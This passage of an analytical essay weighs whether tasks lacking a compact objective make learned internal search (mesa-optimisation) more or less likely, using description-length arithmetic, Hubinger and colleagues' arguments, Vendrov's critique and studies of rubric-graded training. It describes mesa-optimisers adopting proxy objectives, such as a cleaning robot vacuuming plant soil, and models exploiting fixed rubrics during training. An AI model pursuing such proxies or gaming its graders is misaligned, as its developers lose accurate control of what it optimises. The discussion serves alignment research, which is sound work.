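When an image is very unlike the ones a network trained on, though, a few rounds of analysis by synthesis could improve its guess.

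### Images that take longer

Brains seem to do extra work on difficult images. Kohitij Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence That Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution of Core Object Recognition Behavior*, looked for images that monkeys and people recognised well but a standard network did not. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and found that they could read the object's identity from the activity there about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for control images. They attributed the delay to recurrent processing, in which neurons send signals back to earlier stages or keep influencing their neighbours. *Beyond core object recognition* similarly describes ordinary recognition as largely solved by one forward sweep, while objects partly hidden behind others are thought to require more processing.

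The role of the recurrent processing is less clear. The model in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* fills in the missing parts of a partly hidden object, so it might use a cat's head and front paws to fill in the half behind a sofa. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* argues that brain activity is consistent with error signals between levels of the visual system. If neurons hold a guess about an object, measure how far it is from the incoming signals and correct it repeatedly, they are doing something quite like gradient descent, which is a central example of search. So a defender can reasonably claim that brains may search when an image is hard to recognize.

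But the extra steps need not be search. They could equally be further rounds of direct calculation, as when someone follows a ball through a series of swaps. Nor does a system need feedback to carry them out, since a circuit that runs four times does the same calculation as a network with four copies of that circuit stacked on top of each other. Kar and colleagues found that very deep forward networks predicted the late brain responses better than shallower ones did, which suggests that extra layers can replace recurrence. (If the recurrent process were a search, the stacked version would be one too.)

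Easy photographs are enough for the counterexample, because nobody has written compact rules even for recognising a cat in full view and good light.

In *Analyzing Vision at the Complexity Level* (1990), John Tsotsos proved that a general form of visual search is NP-complete, which may look like a more fundamental obstacle. The task is to decide whether some set of an image's pixels matches a target closely enough, when the solver cannot use the target to choose which pixels to examine. Even a 10 × 10 pixel image has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, sets of pixels. If the solver can use the target to guide its choice, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the image. Tsotsos concluded that brains cannot be solving the general problem and must rely on shortcuts, such as attention and a hierarchy of increasingly abstract representations.

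"Visual search" here means the task of finding something in an image, not an algorithm. The proof shows that the worst cases are hard, as with contracts that have a 3-SAT formula hidden in them, but a network can label ordinary photographs well without solving those worst cases.

### Whether judgement is different

A defender could still say that perception is special. Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that evolution has been refining perception and movement for a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. On this view, people can see without deliberating because they inherit highly specialised machinery for seeing, whereas judgement requires slow comparison. This might explain why seeing and judging differ in humans, but it is a weaker reason to expect the same difference in neural networks, which usually start from random parameters whichever of the two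 they are going to learn.

Some human judgement also seems to work by recognition. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so it seemed to come from familiarity with patterns that occur in games rather than from better general memory.

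Remembering a position is different from choosing a move, so Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996) studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, faced several strong opponents at once and had much less time than usual for each move. He performed only about 100 rating points below his normal standard, which they took as evidence that he relied mainly on recognition. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made considerably more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, so looking ahead seems to matter too. Some neural networks also choose strong chess moves in a single pass, though researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside at least one of them.

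The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, who direct firefighters at the scene of a fire, about difficult decisions they had made. The commanders usually described thinking of only one option, which they recognised as suitable for that type of fire, whereas Klein had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another option only if they couldn't make the first one work. This process is another borderline case of search. The evidence also relies on the commanders' memories of their own thinking, which are not a reliable guide to largely tacit skills.

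Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors in intuitive judgement, to find out when such intuitions deserve trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen or what will work, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighting and chess meet both requirements fairly well, while stock picking and long-range political forecasting meet them poorly, however confident the experts feel.

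Courts are a doubtful case. A judge who refuses bail never finds out what the defendant would have done if released, and a judge who decides a contract dispute may learn nothing more unless one side appeals, perhaps a year later. In a 1992 review of research on expert performance, James Shanteau listed court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the experts who tended to perform poorly. Novelists also wait a long time for feedback, and they rarely learn from it which sentences were at fault.

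Unlike a judge, a model trained to predict rulings gets feedback on every prediction, because training compares each one with the actual decision. Lack of feedback would therefore not stop it from learning to imitate judges, though it would have no better information than they do about whether their decisions were right. A direct policy would still need new cases to resemble old ones. New photographs of cats largely resemble old ones, but evidence from vision networks cannot establish whether the same is true of disputes or plots.

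Image recognition is a counterexample to the claim that every task without compact rules requires internal search, so that claim is false. But it does not show that any system decides legal disputes or writes good fiction without search.

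## Whether lacking a compact objective makes internal search less likely

The lack of a compact objective could be a reason to expect *less* internal search. A mesa-optimiser must contain an objective to score its candidates. If nobody can write a compact objective for rulings or novels, a network might need a lot of capacity to store one, or might not be able to store one at all.

This argument is more reasonable than the original inference, because it at least concerns what a model would have to contain. It relies on one of Hubinger and colleagues' arguments for expecting mesa-optimisers.

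### A short search instead of a long list

Hubinger and colleagues thought that base optimisers generally favour simpler learned algorithms, and that a search procedure is a compressed version of the behaviour it produces. A network that searches can store a way of working out what to do instead of storing an action for every situation.

Their example is a network that has to output a path through a maze. For a long, complicated maze, a list of every turn takes a lot of space, while a general method for finding paths takes little. So a training process that favoured short descriptions strongly enough might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if training used only one.

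A search program is shorter than a list of turns only if the path is long enough. Suppose the path passes 10,000 junctions, with two ways to go at each. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. Breadth-first search takes about a dozen lines of code, perhaps 400 characters, which is 3,200 bits at 8 bits per character. That includes the objective, a test for whether a square is the exit. With only 1,000 junctions, the list would take 1,000 bits and be shorter than the search.

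The argument therefore applies to tasks where good behaviour takes a lot of space to list but follows from something short. Hubinger and colleagues give chess, Go and shogi as good examples, because a single strategy, tree search guided by estimates, works well across their huge number of positions. The argument doesn't apply to a classifier trained on random noise, because the classifier's answers don't follow from anything shorter than the noise.

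A maze solver can read the layout of the maze from its input. On most tasks, a model that searches would also need a world model, meaning stored knowledge that lets it predict what each candidate would lead to. Search is then the shorter option if

*S* + *W* + *O* < *D*

where *S* is the number of bits for the search procedure, *W* for the world model, *O* for the objective and *D* for the shortest direct policy that does equally well.

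In an invented example, the search procedure takes 10,000 bits, the world model 50,000, the objective 500 and the direct policy 200,000. Search takes 60,500 bits in total, less than a third of what the direct policy takes. If the task has no compact objective, and the shortest one that works takes 180,000 bits, search takes 240,000 bits and the direct policy is shorter. With these numbers, search is no longer shorter once the objective reaches 140,000 bits.

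### Which side grows more

That calculation made the objective 360 times as long but kept the direct policy the same length, which is hard to justify. If the criterion for a good answer is complicated, a policy whose answers meet it must reflect those complications, even if the policy doesn't represent the criterion. Adding the same 179,500 bits to the direct policy makes it 379,500 bits long, so search is still shorter by 139,500 bits. Search becomes the longer option only if the objective grows by over 139,500 bits more than the direct policy does.

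Complicating the criterion could add more bits to a policy that searches or to one that acts directly. Suppose a delivery robot must also avoid waking people at night. If the robot searches, and already predicts how much noise its actions make, it needs one more term in its objective, perhaps 1,000 bits. A direct policy might need changes to how it approaches doors, sets down parcels and chooses streets. If 300 stored responses each need 100 more bits, the changes add 30,000 bits. In this case, complicating the criterion strengthens the argument for search.

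Judging answers can take more knowledge than producing a good one. A cook who always makes the same excellent soup needs one recipe, while a critic who can score any dish has to know about many kinds of food and how each can go wrong. A model that searches is more like the critic, because it has to score every candidate it generates, including the strange ones. A direct policy only has to produce one good answer to each request, so it could write decent sonnets in one safe style without containing anything that can rank sonnets in other styles.

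*O* never has to be more than slightly larger than *D*, because the objective can always be the trivial kind that fits even a thermostat, with a score of 1 for the direct policy's own answer and 0 for any other. But a model that searched with this objective would already contain the whole direct policy, so the search would be pointless. The random yes-or-no table has only this kind of objective, because the table itself is the only criterion. The closer a task is to this extreme, the more its lack of a compact objective reduces the likelihood of internal search.

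Nobody knows *O* or *D* for legal rulings or fiction, but many legal principles are probably more like the robot's noise rule than the critic's knowledge. For example, "people should not profit from their own wrongdoing" takes one line to state, but it affects inheritance, insurance, contracts and much else.

A model might also contain much of the objective already. A language model trained to predict reviews and arguments about books may learn to represent what readers admire in a novel. If it does, a search could reuse that representation, and the model would need additional bits only to connect the search to it. A direct policy could use the same representation, but it would still need to store the steps for turning it into a finished chapter.

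### Scoring candidates accurately

A search can also fail because its scores are wrong. In the forum discussion of the 2019 paper, one participant objected that search generalises well only if the system can accurately determine which options it has, what they would lead to and how good those consequences would be. A route planner with a good map can do all this, but a model that proposes settlements to a dispute might misjudge any of the three.

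The cost of inaccurate scores is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, and that the model's scores also do so and have a correlation of ρ with the true quality. If the model picks the highest-scoring of *N* candidates, the expected quality of its choice is

ρ × *m<sub>N</sub>*

standard deviations above the average candidate, where *m<sub>N</sub>* is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 10 candidates, *m<sub>N</sub>* is about 1.54. Perfect scores therefore gain 1.54 standard deviations, scores with a correlation of 0.3 gain 0.46, and random scores gain nothing. With 100 candidates, a correlation of 0.3 gains 0.75. If a direct policy could use the computation for 10 candidates to produce a single answer half a standard deviation better than the average candidate, it would beat the less accurate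 search.

This calculation treats the errors as random noise, but a systematic error is worse. If a model overrates every story with a twist ending, generating more candidates makes it more likely to find a bad story with a twist, so a longer search can produce a worse result.

However, an evaluator doesn't have to be compact to be accurate. Image networks score photographs for "cat" very accurately using millions of parameters, though nobody can write down the rule. So if people can judge answers reliably but cannot explain how, a model may be able to learn to score them. A disputed or unsettled criterion is a more serious problem for search, because there may be no consistent scores to learn. (Inconsistent judgements also make it harder to train a good direct policy, so even this does not clearly favour one over the other.)

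### Simple proxies as internal objectives

A mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the criterion its developers care about, as in the mazes with green arrows, because training selects a model by its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. If the floor is the easiest place to get dust during training, the robot will clean well. If it later discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant, it may do that instead.

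A proxy like this can be much shorter than the real criterion. If a 2,000-bit proxy replaces the 180,000-bit objective in the earlier calculation, search needs 62,000 bits and is again the shorter option.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that proxies reduce the computation a model needs when it runs. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care directly about food, pain and company. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Evolution made pain unpleasant, so children avoid stubbing their toes without that calculation. Similarly, a base optimiser can select a model whose objective already contains useful proxies, which leaves the model more computation for planning.

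A bias towards short programs would also favour short objectives. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argues that there are many short, powerful optimisers with very simple objectives, and that most of those objectives differ from the intended one. So the bias that favours search may also replace a complicated intended objective with a simple proxy.

This is a good reply to the claim that a task with a complicated criterion needs a complicated internal objective. But a fair comparison between search and a direct policy has to let both be approximate. If a 2,000-bit proxy is accurate enough for training, a cruder direct policy might be too, and it could be much shorter than 200,000 bits. A proxy also has to track the criterion across the training cases. "Reach the result that most similar cases reached" might be an excellent proxy for routine rulings, but it would do badly if the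 similarities were misleading in many of the training cases.

A short proxy for the intended objective is hardly reassuring to people worried about mesa-optimisers. A task without a compact objective might be less likely to produce a model that searches, but a model that did search would probably have a different objective from the intended one.

### Judging and producing

Judging an answer is often easier than producing it. Anyone can check whether a proposed subset of numbers adds up to a target, but finding one may take a long search. Writing seems similar, since many people who could never write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one. If a learned evaluator is simpler than a direct policy, a model could use it to guide a search even though nobody can write down what it evaluates.

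Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this for short stories. They defined a model's generative ability *G* as the average quality of a single answer, and its self-verification ability *V<sup>(N)</sup>* as the average quality of the answer it picks from *N* of its own. The model has a generation-verification gap if, for some *N*,

*V<sup>(N)</sup>* − *G* > 0.

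Two language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote several stories for each prompt. Each model then compared its own stories in pairs and picked the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the stories' true quality. Picking from just two stories improved quality, picking from more improved it further, and the larger model gained more than the smaller one.

This shows that a search guided by a model's own judgement can improve its writing. But the researchers' program ran the search by calling the model repeatedly, and the model wrote each story in the usual way. If the model had already compared many whole stories internally and chosen by the same judgement, picking from several finished ones should have helped less. The improvement is therefore weak evidence against a thorough internal search over whole stories, though the model could still have compared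 a few plot ideas or possible next sentences.

The definition of the gap is also weak, because any positive difference counts. Even scores that barely correlate with quality would produce a gap under the bell-curve formula. The experiment also depends on GPT-5.2's criteria for a good story.

People judge stories fairly consistently, though not perfectly. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work that found moderate agreement among expert readers, with a κ of about 0.6. κ measures agreement beyond chance, so if two readers would agree half the time by guessing, a κ of 0.6 means they agree 80 per cent of the time. In the team's own study, three professional annotators compared stories from a model before and after further training. They preferred the story written after training 70.5 per cent of the time and were unanimous on 70.8 per cent of comparisons. If each had chosen independently with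 the same overall preference, they would have been unanimous only about 38 per cent of the time. They therefore seem to have shared a standard, which a learned evaluator needs.

Even an excellent evaluator cannot write a story by itself, though. A program that scored random strings of letters would never come across a good story. It needs something to propose decent stories, and a system that can do that is already most of a direct policy. A direct policy alone therefore takes fewer bits to describe than a direct policy plus an evaluator and a search procedure. The reason to add search is that it uses more computation to improve the answers, which is a different argument from the one about compression.

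### Where learned graders and rubrics sit

Recent work on training relies heavily on learned evaluators. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Grading is straightforward in mathematics or programming, where a program can often check the answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), no program can verify answers to the vast majority of real tasks. For these tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "the story has a clear plot", and a language model usually does the grading.

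Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric for each question. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, their best method did up to 31 per cent better, in relative terms, than one using a grader that gave a single overall rating. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model turns an expert evaluator's judgements of short stories into a rubric that a weaker grader can follow. The rubric is an explicit proxy for a criterion nobody had written down, but it is part of the training process, and the trained model doesn't have to represent it.

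Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories, the frozen copy compared them in pairs under one criterion at a time, and each story's score was the fraction of the other seven that it beat. The team added a new criterion every 100 training steps and gave it half the total weight. The annotators preferred the resulting model 70.5 per cent of the time.

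They changed the criteria because a fixed rubric is a proxy that training can exploit. When they trained a model on an unchanging rubric, its score rose steadily, but its stories did not consistently improve on the original model's. In another test, they trained each model on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. One would expect this from a search with a systematic error in its scores, but here the base optimiser does the searching, over the course of training, and the result is a changed policy.

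Legal work offers a similar example. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into style, content and reasoning. For style, they wrote an explicit formula that measures how far an answer differs from real Chinese judicial documents in features such as conjunction frequency and sentence length. On a test where guessing would score 50 per cent, the formula scored 79 per cent and a learned grader about 82. So part of a criterion that sounds hard to specify has a fairly compact proxy, though a ruling could match those statistics and still be wrong.

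Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LegalEvolver*, chose a legal task with a usable test. Their model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts the applicable articles of law, the charge and the prison term. The researchers compare these predictions with the recorded judgment, which tests whether the model agrees with the court, not whether the court was right. The model can look things up, and a separate language model grades its queries with rubrics. For example, if a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it, a useful query is whether the victim meant to hand over the property, because this distinguishes fraud from theft. A model that then weighs theft against fraud in its written reasoning is comparing candidate charges. But the rubrics only grade its queries, so they are not the objective it would use to choose a charge.

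*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the criterion most directly. It adds a rubric for each writing request to the prompt, both in training and afterwards, when a small separate model supplies the rubric. On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests with an automated grader, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.863, up from 0.681 before this training.

| Work | Evaluator during training | What remains when the trained model runs |
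|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | A frozen copy of the starting model | Nothing. The model writes without the grader. |
| Cai and colleagues | Learned graders for style, content and reasoning | Nothing inside the model. In a separate test, a grader picked the best of several models' answers. |
| Yang and colleagues | Recorded judgments, and a language model with rubrics | Nothing. The model can still look up legal sources. |
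| Zhao and colleagues | A larger language model with a rubric for each request | The rubric, as part of the prompt, but not the grader. |

In all four projects, the grader is outside the model that does the task. The projects show that developers can train a model on a task without a compact objective, but not that the trained model contains an evaluator or searches with one. Scores could have improved because training stored the results of the grader's judgements in a better direct policy, which would be amortised optimisation. They could also have improved because the model learned to predict the grader's judgements and choose between possible answers accordingly.

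*Writer-R1* changes the calculation about bits. If the rubric is in the prompt, the model's parameters don't have to store that part of the criterion, so *O* could be small even for a complicated task. The model would still need to interpret the rubric, but it could follow an instruction like "use vivid detail" by writing vividly from the start, without comparing drafts.

### Whether training selects for short programs

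Arguments from description length matter only if training favours short programs. Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that it does not favour them strongly enough. The shortest program can be very slow. For sorting, for example, it may be one that shuffles the list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for 10 different items. Vendrov thought that human programmers tend to write searches with simple objectives because short programs save their time, which usually costs more than computer time.

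Gradient descent works under different constraints. In Vendrov's illustration, the developers fix a budget of at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training then looks for the parameters that perform best within that budget, and a model gains nothing by using less of it. The budget allows 5 billion operations in total, so a search through 1,000 candidates could use only 5 million on each, while a direct policy could use all 5 billion on one answer. A "diffuse bundle of heuristics" might well make better use of those operations than a search would.

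The savings in length may also be too small to matter. A network with 100 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 1.6 billion bits. Saving 139,500 bits, as search did in the first calculation, would free less than 0.01 per cent of that space. The savings matter more in a small network or one that has to do many tasks. Saving the same amount on each of 10,000 tasks would free nearly 1.4 billion bits. Hubinger and colleagues made the related suggestion that a limited model size pushes training towards compressed policies, because training has to fit as much performance as possible into the available space.

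A program that is short as code may be long as a network, because a network without shared layers needs a separate copy of a procedure for each repetition. If the hypothetical search procedure and world model had to run 20 times in sequence within one forward pass, the copies would take 20 × 60,000 = 1.2 million bits, six times as many as the direct policy.

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that it doesn't require training to measure length. If a behaviour depends on only a few parameters, the others can take any value, so many settings of the network produce that behaviour. Suppose a tiny network has 1,000 parameters, each 0 or 1. If one behaviour fixes 60 of them and another fixes 200, the first has 2<sup>940</sup> settings and the second has 2<sup>800</sup>. A random setting is then 2<sup>140</sup>, or about 10<sup>42</sup>, times as likely to produce the first. Training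 starts from random parameters, so it may be more likely to arrive at behaviours with many settings.

When a reader made a version of this argument, Vendrov answered that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, roughly a measure of a function's size, rather than functions with a short description. Small random fluctuations, for example, have a low norm but no short description. He also gave the example of a model that consists of a single square grid of parameters. The shortest description of its behaviour is generally the grid itself. Some grids have simpler behaviour, but a random grid almost never does, so he thought the pressure towards such grids was negligible. The reader had meant simplicity at a coarser level, where behaviours that differ only in small details count as the same, and it isn't clear that the example refutes this version of the argument.

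John Wentworth gave two further reasons to expect search, in his broad sense of a general method for solving problems. One is that useful shortcuts often depend on the environment and not on the goal. The busy shopper's habit of looking for a gap in the calendar first, for instance, also works for planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. A model trained on many goals in the same environment could therefore use one set of shortcuts for all of them. With the invented numbers, 10 goals with objectives of 500 bits each need 10,000 + 50,000 + 10 × 500 = 65,000 bits for search, while 10 separate direct policies of 200,000 bits would need 2 million. (Policies for related goals would probably share a lot, so the real difference would be smaller.)

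His other reason is that search is recursive, because a good way to solve a problem is to split it into smaller problems and apply the same method to each. Each smaller problem has its own goal, so a method that accepts different goals is useful even if the model has only one overall goal.

Recursion also weakens the idea that models are less likely to search when a task lacks a compact objective. The smaller problems within a task may have compact objectives even if the whole task has none. Nobody can write a formula for a good detective novel, but "get the detective to the station before the train leaves" is a clear goal that a writer can check a plan against. A model could search for solutions to such problems and use direct heuristics for style and choice of subject.

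Vendrov's post already allowed for exceptions. It says that search may still have the advantage in environments with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, where the lack of shortcuts means there is little or no penalty for searching. Vendrov also thought that evolution selects for short descriptions more strongly than gradient descent does, because it has to specify a brain through a much smaller genome. Hubinger and colleagues agree that ordinary deep learning has no such bottleneck, since it sets every parameter directly.

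Vendrov's point about computation applies whichever definition of search one uses. A model with a fixed amount of compute gains from a general method only if that method gives better answers than a specialised one using the same compute. A general method might do so on a task with thousands of kinds of subproblem, but apparently doesn't for labelling cats.

### When each conclusion follows

Lacking a compact objective makes internal search less likely if training strongly favours short programs, the objective must be long to work, and a direct policy can do the task without encoding most of it. Even if training doesn't favour short programs, search is less likely when the model cannot learn to score candidates accurately and this problem affects a direct policy less. Imitating a court's house style might be such a task, if a model can learn the style from examples but would need far more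 information to score every possible way of writing a judgment.

Complicating the criterion makes search *more likely* if it adds more length to the direct policy than to the objective. This can happen when each principle affects many different responses, as the robot's noise rule did. Training must still favour the shorter option, and the search must fit within the compute available to the model.

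Lacking a compact objective has no effect on the likelihood of internal search if the difference in length doesn't affect what training produces, or if solutions with and without search lengthen equally and training already strongly favored one of them. It also has no effect if the model can use a short proxy, or a representation it already has, that adds about as much length as a compact objective would. For a large network trained on rulings or fiction, no effect seems at least as plausible as either of the other outcomes, because the network has plenty of room for a long objective or a long policy. Whether it searches would then depend on how much search improves its answers.

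## Which features of a task do give reason to expect search

Search helps much more with chess than with addition. Missing rules do not explain this difference, so a better argument for internal search has to start from other features of the task.

### Many different situations

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that diverse tasks favour mesa-optimisers, and illustrated this with a simple model that measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking one option out of eight takes three bits. Doing a task well takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the trained model when it runs.

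Suppose a task has *N* instances, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits in total. The model supplies *x* bits itself on each instance, and training has to spend *f*(*x*) bits to make it capable of this. Training spends the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits on tuning the model's policy, and has to divide them among all *N* instances. The model can spend its own *x* bits entirely on the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives

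(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the *x* that makes this as large as possible. Raising *x* slightly gains one bit per bit at run time and loses *f*′(*x*)/*N* bits of tuning, where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The gain and the loss balance when

*f*′(*x*) = *N*.

This is the maximum if *f* gets steeper as *x* grows and if it is feasible in training, which means that *f*(*x*) is no greater than *P*.

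For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. The slope is 2*x*, so the best *x* is *N*/2, up to a limit of 100, where learning to optimise uses up all the training.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits of tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total if *x* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 (the limit) | 0 | 100 | 10 |

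Optimising at run time improves the total by only a quarter of one per cent with 10 instances, but makes it ten times as large with 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, whose tuning of plants was spread over a wide range of environments and so produced simple policies, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out what to do where they are.

The formula doesn't include how hard a task is to specify, so two tasks with the same *P*, *N* and *f* have the same best *x*, even if one can be specified in a line and nobody can write a specification for the other. A missing specification could affect the best *x* only by changing one of these quantities. If it made learning to search take four times the resources, for instance, the best *x* for 100 instances would fall from 50 to 12.5.

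### How far to trust the formula

The quantity *x* measures how far the model narrows down its options, not how it does so. Someone who adds two 20-digit numbers narrows about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible totals down to one, or about 67 bits, without ever comparing two totals. So a large *x* is a reason to expect a lot of work at run time, but that work could be direct calculation rather than search.

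If the model gets its bits by trying candidates at random, each additional bit doubles the number of candidates it must try. Five bits take about 32 candidates, and 50 bits take about 10<sup>15</sup>. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power caps *x*. If a model can try only a million candidates, it can gain about 20 bits, however many instances the task has.

The formula also assumes that *f* does not depend on *N*, on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues called this "blatantly false" for anything like a human optimiser, because good searches contain knowledge about their subject. For example, finding the longest route through a network of roads is hard in general but easy if every road is one-way and no route returns to its starting point.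 A search that exploits this is a different program from one that does not. The reply was that *f* would vary somewhat, but that tasks differ mostly in how much optimisation they need.

This disagreement matters a lot for the result. Suppose that search becomes harder to learn in proportion to the diversity of the task, so that *f*(*x*) = *Nx*²/10. The total is then *P*/*N* − *x*²/10 + *x*, and the best *x* is 5 for all three values of *N* in the table, so diversity no longer favours run-time optimisation.

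A different choice of *f* makes the change sudden. Half a search algorithm may be useless, so suppose training has to spend 5,000 bits before the model gains anything, and another *x*² bits after that. With 141 instances or fewer, training does best by not teaching the model to optimise. With 142, the best *x* jumps from 0 to about 71. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it might not find the search algorithm even with 142 instances or more.

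### Instances that share structure

The most questionable assumption is that each instance needs its own policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague, because one can divide a task into instances at several levels. For example, an environment might always have the same broad layout with random details, while another might have two quite different layouts with few variations on each.

What matters is how many instances benefit from the same tuning. If each bit of tuning helps with *M* instances instead of one, the total becomes

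*M*(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

and the maximum is where *f*′(*x*) = *N*/*M*. A task with 1,000 instances and *M* = 100 behaves like one with only 10, so in the first example the best *x* falls from 100 to 5.

This is why varied images need not require search. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, and hardly any two are alike. But the same edge and curve detectors are useful in nearly all of them, so the effective number of instances is far smaller than the number of photographs. The forum post *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* gives a similar example from a simple video game. The levels vary, but all buzzsaws look and behave alike, so an agent needs only a few heuristics to recognise the objects. Nim is the extreme case, because Bouton's rule works in every position.

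*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports experiments that varied the number of tasks used to train small transformers. Each task was a hidden linear rule that the transformer had to infer from a few examples. In a one-dimensional version, the examples might show that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, and the transformer would have to predict what 5 gives. A model that had memorised training tasks with multipliers of 1, 2 and 5 would predict about 10, because 2 fits the examples best of the three. Ridge regression, a general method that estimates the multiplier from the examples alone, would predict just under 15.

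Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising method. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold somewhat below 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768), they behaved like ridge regression, even on tasks they had never seen. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) consistently found the same shift, including in a different setting with balls and urns.

So diversity did favour a general method, as the formula predicts. But that method, ridge regression, can be calculated directly. With one multiplier to estimate, ridge regression divides the sum of each input times its output by the sum of the squared inputs plus a small constant. Without the constant, the example gives (1 × 3 + 2 × 6)/(1² + 2²) = 3. The memorising method is more like a comparison of candidates, because it weights every stored task by how well it fits the examples. The experiments compared the transformers'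 outputs with those of the two methods, so they do not establish what the networks computed. A network could also approach the ridge answer by something like gradient descent. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* raises this possibility about similar results.

The outcome of training also doesn't necessarily depend on which of the two methods is better, although the formula assumes it does. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that memorisation and generalisation happen in largely independent parts of a small transformer. On their account, the threshold depends on how memorisation scales with the number of tasks, and a network can learn the general method and later lose it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical number of tasks,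 about 7,000 in its experiments, a transformer settles on the general method and never goes on to memorise.

### Branching consequences

Hubinger and colleagues attribute the success of search in chess, Go and shogi partly to branching, which means that each choice leads to further choices. With 30 legal moves on every turn, there are 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, and a move that looks good may lose to one particular reply. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, given reasonable limits on its computation.

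In the comments, one reader doubted this, citing AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and combines a network with a built-in search. The reader expected the network to be very good without the search, and to keep improving with more size and training. The respondent put the network alone at roughly the level of an International Master, which is strong but well below the best humans, and suspected that it already did some search internally. Both agreed that adding search would improve play at any given level of compute, so much of the dispute was about what level of play is good enough.

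AlphaZero has a perfect simulator because it knows the rules of chess exactly. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, had no such simulator, and their developers did not give them a built-in search like AlphaZero's. Planning has generally worked less well where there are very many possible actions, important information is hidden, or chance plays a large part. Branching makes looking ahead more valuable, but it can also make looking ahead require too much computation.

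Branching is a good reason to expect search if the value of a choice depends on details of what follows, no shortcut summarises those details, and the model can predict them reasonably well. Nim shows that exact rules and many branches are not enough by themselves to expect search.

### Constraints that interact

When the parts of an answer constrain each other, a solver cannot settle each part on its own. For example, a crossword solver may write a plausible word at 1 across and discover, three clues later, that nothing fits at 2 down.

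Suppose an answer has five parts, with ten options for each. If each part has one right option regardless of the others, and the solver can check each part separately, it needs at most 50 checks. If only one of the 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 combinations works, and a wrong combination reveals nothing about the others, the solver needs about 50,000 checks on average. Most real problems are somewhere in between. In a crossword, for example, a crossing letter rules out many words at once.

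Interaction alone does not establish a need for search either, as 2-SAT shows. There is stronger reason to expect search when early choices often look acceptable, fail later for reasons that are hard to foresee, and cannot be easily repaired. Crosswords and timetables have this feature, although their constraints are completely explicit. People may well be better at writing down rules for such tasks than for recognising a cat, so this feature could even be more common among tasks that are easy to specify.

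### Predicting people who optimise

Legal and literary tasks involve people, who often compare possible actions before choosing one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model that has to reason about people will probably have to reason about optimisation, and could then reuse the same machinery to do its own optimisation. They add that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including internal motives for choosing one option over another.

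One commenter objected that this conflates two possibilities. A model might represent a person as part of the world, much as a chess program represents its opponent. Or the model might itself become a human-like reasoner, because that is a good way to produce human-like output. The commenter thought only the second would make the model a mesa-optimiser in the intended sense, and was unsure how likely that was.

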